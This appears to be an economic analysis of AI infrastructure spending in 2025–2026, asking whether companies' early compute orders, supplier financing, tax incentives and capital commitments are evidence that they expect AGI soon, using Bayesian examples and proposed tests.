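Nvidia also makes it easier for its customers to order. They took an average of 60 days to pay their bills in July, up from 45 in April, because Nvidia had given some creditworthy customers longer to pay on large agreements covering several quarters. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia had invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI labs and was working with financial firms to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. Analysts had already asked in 2025 whether such arrangements overstated demand.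 In one such arrangement, Nvidia and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, which largely uses Nvidia's chips.

Supplier finance lets a company order compute sooner and in larger amounts than its own cash would allow. The orders still reflect real demand, since Anthropic needed the compute and soon ran short of it.

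The four largest buyers show little sign of inflated orders so far. They were still raising their guidance in the summer, and the one cut in October came from late deliveries. Padded orders would show up as cancellations after supply improved, but rents had been falling for only a few weeks by the end of November, so it may be too early to see them. Alphabet's commitments deserve the most attention because, if the reported eightfold rise is right, they grew much faster than its capital expenditure, which roughly doubled. Padding could explain the difference, but longer contracts could explain it equally well.

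### Immediate tax deductions

American tax law gave buyers another possible reason to hurry. A company normally deducts the cost of a computer from its taxable income over several years. Under the rules at the start of 2025, it could deduct 40 percent at once for equipment that entered service that year, 20 percent in 2026 and nothing extra from 2027. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 permanently replaced this schedule with an immediate deduction of the full cost for equipment acquired after January 19, 2025.

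Deducting a chip's full price at once, instead of over the standard five-year schedule, gives the buyer the same total deduction earlier. At the 21 percent federal tax rate and 8 percent interest, that is worth about 2.6 percent of the chip's price. The new rule is permanent, so buyers who wait until next year get the same benefit and have little tax reason to buy sooner.

The old rules rewarded buying early only slightly, since moving a purchase from 2026 to 2025 would have gained about half a percent of the price. Under the new rules, a company can still gain about 1.6 percent by getting equipment ready for use in December instead of January, because it receives the deduction a year earlier, but chips improve by that much in about two weeks.

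The spending figures also don't seem to fit a rush to use a tax break. If companies had brought purchases forward, spending would have jumped after July 2025 and then dropped. In the third quarter of 2026 it was 84 percent higher than a year before and still rising. The law left profitable companies with more cash to spend, which probably helped, but on these numbers it could have shifted a purchase by weeks. A data center's building shell generally does not qualify for the deduction.

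## Whether front-loading separates short from long AGI expectations

By late 2026, Alphabet had committed more than four times its annual capital budget, and Alphabet, Amazon and Meta were all spending more cash than they took in. One explanation is that they expect AGI soon. Pueyo argues in *When Will We Make God?* that the large cloud companies would not be investing so much if they thought godlike AI was 10, 20 or 30 years away. This spending is evidence of short timelines only if the same companies would spend less when expecting a long wait.

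### How far an early order should move an observer

Suppose 90 percent of companies with short timelines front-load, and so do 70 percent of companies with long timelines. A company with a short timeline is then 1.29 times as likely to order early as one with a long timeline. Bayes' rule multiplies the observer's starting odds by this likelihood ratio, so an early order raises the odds that the company has a short timeline from 1:1 to 1.29:1, or from 50 to 56 percent. The table compares this case with one in which front-loading is rarer. Both cases start at 50 percent and use invented percentages for companies.

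| Short-timeline companies that front-load | Long-timeline companies that front-load | Chance of a short timeline after an early order | After no early order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 56% | 25% |
| 50% | 10% | 83% | 36% |

The early order is much better evidence in the second case, although fewer short-timeline companies place one, because long-timeline companies hardly ever do.

Other motives for ordering early can make an early order weak evidence of a short timeline. In the second row, 50 percent of short-timeline companies and 10 percent of long-timeline companies front-load. If four other motives each have an independent 25 percent chance of making any company front-load, those shares rise to 84 and 72 percent. The likelihood ratio then falls from 5 to about 1.2, and an early order raises the probability of a short timeline to only 54 percent.

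Early orders from several companies are weaker evidence of what the industry believes than independent orders would be, because the companies all buy in the same market. If a chip shortage made five companies order early, their orders are hardly more informative than one. If the five orders were independent, their likelihood ratios of 1.29 would multiply to 3.5 and raise the probability of short AGI expectations to 78 percent.

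### Other reasons to order early

Many chips pay for themselves quickly. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) estimates that a new AI data center repays its cost in about a year. In its estimate, a rack of 72 GB200 GPUs costs $4.5 million, including its share of the land and building, and would rent for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year and cost about $0.2 million a year to run. The rental figures use major cloud companies' advertised prices and assume that every GPU is always rented. Even at half the lower price, the rack would repay its cost in about a year and a half, which is soon enough for a buyer with any timeline.

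Much of the demand also comes from outside the companies trying to build AGI. Epoch AI estimates that the best-funded frontier developers, including the AI labs inside Google and Meta, probably use less than half of the world's AI compute.

A company may buy chips now for present income or because it expects AGI soon. An observer could distinguish these motives by watching whether the company keeps buying when rents fall too low to cover the cost of new chips. A company that buys for income should stop, while one that expects AGI within three years might keep buying for its own research. Looking for idle chips would work less well, because a lab that ordered too many can use the spare ones for research.

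A buyer who expects prices to rise wants to fix today's price but may not mind when the chips arrive, whereas a buyer with a short timeline wants them running soon. Fixed-price contracts for late delivery, or stockpiles of components that are getting more expensive, therefore suggest that the buyer fears higher prices. Nvidia's large memory purchases in 2026 fit that description. The price terms of the AI labs' contracts are mostly secret, so outsiders can't apply the same test to them.

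Companies that order early only to secure scarce supply can be expected to cancel or resell once supply improves, while companies that need compute before AGI would take delivery and use it. The startups reselling rented GPUs in late 2026 behaved like the first group, but the largest buyers had not yet started to cancel.

Fear of rivals could explain a large part of the spending. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), models AI companies competing for a few dominant positions. Because each company gains partly at the others' expense, together they invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount, or about three times where demand responds less to price. In the model, companies also rush to commit early for a head start. At 1.5 times, a third of the four largest companies' capital expenditure in 2026, or about $240 billion, would be excess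 investment caused by the race. Fortune (2026) reported that the BIS used similar modelling in its annual report and found that the whole sector's payoff could fall below the cost of the investment if returns disappoint.

The best test of this explanation would be how companies respond when a rival slows down for reasons unrelated to AI progress. A company that was spending out of fear of that rival should cut back, while one that expects AGI soon should keep spending. When Microsoft gave up planned data center sites in late 2024, competitors took them. This is only slight evidence that fear of Microsoft wasn't their main motive, because any company short of capacity would want a site that was ready sooner.

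Spending driven by rivalry sometimes reflects beliefs about AGI. A company that spends because a competitor might build AGI within three years must think that has some chance of happening, but a company that spends to keep its cloud customers need not have any view on AGI.

Tax is the weakest of these explanations. The Tax Foundation, a research group in Washington, calculated that the 2025 tax law raised the annual return on 15 sample projects by an average of 0.88 percentage points. That makes more projects worth building, but the rules are permanent, so they give companies little reason to hurry. The Tax Foundation has also analysed proposals in Congress that would make companies deduct data center investments over several years instead of at once. If such a law took effect on a known date, it would provide a clear test, because purchases made for tax reasons should jump just before that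 date and drop afterwards, while a short AGI timeline gives a company no reason to time its purchases that way.

Companies can also build too much because nobody yet knows how useful a new technology will be. A Federal Reserve (2026) note applies a 2007 model by Li to AI, in which the size of technological advances is unknown at first. Its historical examples are the building of canals and railroads in the 19th century, which ended in substantial overcapacity. The builders were optimistic but were not working towards a deadline like AGI.

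In 2026, rents were high, chips were scarce and competition was intense, so companies with long timelines probably behaved more like those in the first row of the table than those in the second. An early order that year was therefore weak evidence that the buyer expected AGI soon.

### When a company that expects AGI soon holds back

Conversely, an observer can mistake a cautious order for a sign of long timelines. Amodei thought AGI was close but limited Anthropic's orders in case revenue came later. Outsiders may also misjudge which buyers are cautious. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic was buying an amount "comparable to what the biggest players in the game are buying".

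Lenders can also keep a company from buying chips early. Suppose a company wants to borrow $10 billion for chips that will bring in $30 billion if AGI arrives within three years and $5 billion if it doesn't. The company thinks AGI has a 60 percent chance of arriving by then, so it expects to get $20 billion back. A lender who puts the chance at 20 percent would need the full $30 billion after AGI just to break even, which would leave the company with nothing. The company therefore doesn't order the chips because of the lender's doubts, even though it thinks AGI will probably arrive within three years.

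This problem matters more as companies borrow more. In January, the BIS (2026) expected AI companies to fund a growing share of their investment with debt instead of operating cash flow. It also observed that share prices had risen far above what debt prices implied. Shareholders and lenders could have different beliefs, but their different payoffs could also explain the gap. Shareholders keep the gains if AGI makes a company enormously profitable, while lenders get only repayment and interest. An order that a company pays for from its own cash is therefore better evidence of its forecast than one that depends on lenders.

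A company may also want compute mainly for running AGI. In the simplest models, it should then buy as late as delivery times allow. If reasons like these reduced the share of short-timeline companies that front-load from 90 to 70 percent, while the share among long-timeline companies stayed at 70 percent, an early order would not be evidence for either timeline. If the short-timeline share fell below 70 percent, an early order would be evidence of a long timeline.

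Options on capacity might be better evidence of a company's AGI timeline than firm orders. A company that expects AGI soon but fears bankruptcy has a strong reason to pay for sites it can fill quickly, or for the right to expand within the next three years, while such rights would be of little use to one that wants compute only in the 2030s. Meta's flexible partnerships for 2027 and 2028 fit a short timeline, but a company that expected strong advertising demand might want them too.

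### The case for treating spending as a forecast

Building data centers costs far more than talking about AGI, and Sarma and colleagues argue that this "skin in the game" separates the current boom from earlier waves of AI enthusiasm. The most ambitious single project of the 1980s boom, a knowledge base called Cyc, received about $500 million over a decade. In 2025, large technology companies were spending more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure. The difference is huge, even though comparing one project with several companies' total spending exaggerates it.

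The argument has become stronger since then because the buyers are giving up more. A company may spend spare cash on AI even if it thinks success is unlikely, but if it uses up its free cash flow and accepts a fall in its share price, it probably expects a large return.

In *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* (2025), the venture capitalist David Cahn argued that only AGI could justify the data center proposals then under discussion, which added up to 100 or even 250 gigawatts. At $50 billion per gigawatt, they would cost $5 trillion to $12.5 trillion. If a company signed firm contracts on that scale for delivery within three years, its decision would be hard to explain without a short AGI timeline. But proposals commit companies to much less spending than contracts do, and revenue has grown quickly since Cahn wrote, with Anthropic's annual revenue alone up more than tenfold by August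 2026.

Sarma and colleagues raise three objections to treating spending as a forecast. One is that the evidence is circular, because the companies that invest the most often make the boldest claims about AGI, so their spending and forecasts reinforce each other. An observer who has already taken a chief executive's forecast into account should not treat the company's spending as independent confirmation. This objection is weaker for Microsoft, which spends heavily although Nadella has not given a date for AGI.

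Another objection is that a company may spend heavily just to avoid losing to a rival. If losing the race would cost a company $1 trillion and extra chips would prevent that loss, a 5 percent chance of AGI within three years would justify spending up to $50 billion on the chips. The spending would then show that the company takes a short timeline seriously, but not that it expects one.

The remaining objection is that a handful of very rich companies have few other attractive uses for their capital. That made more sense when they were investing spare cash, though even then they could have returned it to shareholders. By late 2026, some of them were spending more than they took in.

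Wachter and Wachter make the most rigorous attempt to infer beliefs from spending. They explain all the investment from 2024 to 2027 by a jump in AI productivity that happened before 2024, without factoring in the chance of further breakthroughs. If companies did anticipate further breakthroughs, a smaller past jump would explain the same spending. The investment data alone therefore cannot be used to distinguish confidence in existing AI from confidence in AGI.

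Wachter and Wachter repeated the calculation for each company. Productivity would have had to rise by a factor of 2.0 to justify Amazon's investment, 2.5 for Meta's, 3.1 for Alphabet's, 3.6 for Microsoft's and 6.1 for Oracle's. This order does not match what executives say about timing. Zuckerberg wanted to build for the earliest plausible date and Nadella wanted to spread purchases out, yet Microsoft's spending implies more optimism than Meta's. Part of the reason is that the calculation starts from each company's spending in 2022, when Meta already spent more than Microsoft.

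In Wachter and Wachter's model, the industry also appears to be spending far less than the boldest forecasts would justify. They treat Amodei's "country of geniuses" as 300 million additional workers producing $52 trillion a year, about 22 times the AI sector's modeled output at the end of 2027. Companies may doubt the forecast, or they may be unable to finance and build that much capacity so quickly.

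### Observations that would separate the two better

Some details of a purchase could reveal more about the buyer's AGI expectations than the purchase date does. The table lists what buyers who expect AGI soon and those who expect it later should do, and what the public record shows.

| Observation | Short timeline | Long timeline | Record in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium for earlier delivery | Pays extra even without customers waiting | Pays only to avoid losing income | Anthropic paid more for short-term compute during a surge in demand; most contract prices are not public |
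| Buying just before a better chip generation | Buys the old chip if the new one is too far off | Waits | Buyers spent $28.5 billion on GB200s in late 2025, when the better GB300 was already on sale |
| Orders beyond plausible non-AGI demand | Orders more than ordinary AI sales could pay for | Keeps orders within expected sales | Unclear; companies do not publish how much capacity each use needs |
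| Share of commitments arriving before the stated AGI date | High if the compute is for reaching AGI | Follows expected demand | Probably a quarter or less at Anthropic; Meta and Microsoft have given no date |
| Reaction to changed timelines | Changes orders even if sales forecasts stay the same | Changes little in the near term | Spending rose in 2025 while some prominent researchers lengthened their timelines; companies' internal forecasts are not public |

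A buyer who expects AGI in three years can expect 20 percent more computing time before then from a chip delivered now than from the same chip delivered in six months. If computing time is all that matters, the buyer should pay up to 20 percent extra for the earlier delivery. But at the rents of March 2026, an H100 would have earned about $7,500 after electricity in those six months, or 29 percent of its price. A company that cared only about income would have paid a larger premium than one that cared only about AGI. A premium is evidence that a buyer expects AGI soon only if it is clearly larger than the income the buyer would lose by waiting.

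Buying an old chip just before a better one arrives is also a poor test of whether a buyer expects AGI soon. Nvidia announced Blackwell in March 2024. According to Epoch AI's figures, buyers spent about $61 billion on H100s and H200s over the rest of that year, although the GB200 offered 1.9 times as much performance per dollar. Even a buyer with a three-year timeline should have waited up to 17 months for a chip that good. If the wait was six months, buying the H100 made sense only for someone who expected AGI within about 13 months.

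The buyers more likely needed compute at once, could not get Blackwell chips, or were taking delivery of earlier orders. Sales in late 2025 support an explanation based on supply or existing contracts. The GB300 gave about a third more performance per dollar than the GB200, so buyers with a free choice would usually have preferred the GB300, whatever their AGI timelines.

Judging whether orders exceed ordinary demand requires knowing how much revenue would pay for them. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* sets the condition that annual AI revenue must cover depreciation, running costs and the return investors require. Suppose the four largest companies spend $410 billion in 2025, $730 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. If the assets last six years on average and investors require a 10 percent return, the companies need up to $570 billion a year in AI revenue, before running costs.

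By comparison, the three largest cloud businesses together took in about $350 billion a year in late 2025, according to Carpinelli and colleagues, and probably earned most of it from conventional services. But AI revenue is growing fast enough that it might reach $570 billion without AGI. The estimate is also rough because the companies' reported capital expenditure includes projects unrelated to AI and leaves out some of the data center capacity they lease, according to another Federal Reserve note (2026).

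Anthropic is the easiest company to check against a stated date, because Amodei guesses that the "country of geniuses" will arrive by early 2029. If Anthropic spread the payments due between October 2027 and the end of 2030 evenly, about 26 percent of its total commitments would fall due by February 2029. The true share is probably lower, because its payments are likely to grow over time.

Anthropic's payment dates do not suggest that it is trying to get as much compute as possible before AGI. Anthropic may want to run powerful AI for many years afterwards, or the dates may simply reflect the long contracts that suppliers require before they build. The dates when each block of capacity becomes available would be more informative, but Anthropic has not published a full schedule.

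The evidence on how companies react to changed timelines is also ambiguous. Sarma and colleagues report that the median AI researcher's date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 in a 2022 survey to 2047 in a 2023 survey. According to Wachter and Wachter, the capital expenditure of the five largest spenders was about $150 billion in both 2022 and 2023, then rose 51 percent in 2024. With a lead time of about a year, the increase could be a response to shorter timelines, but it could equally be a response to ChatGPT, which came out in late 2022 and brought in millions of customers.

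Cahn noted that prominent researchers were becoming less optimistic about early AGI in 2025. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, spoke of "a decade of agents" rather than AGI in 2027. The five companies still increased their spending by 69 percent that year. Cahn found this surprising, but it makes sense if the companies were responding to customer demand or had not changed their own forecasts.

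A better test would come if a chief executive moved their predicted AGI date several years later while the company's sales stayed on track. If the company then delayed its research clusters but kept building capacity for customers, the forecast was probably driving the research orders. Amodei is the easiest executive to watch for this, because his forecast range ends in early 2029.
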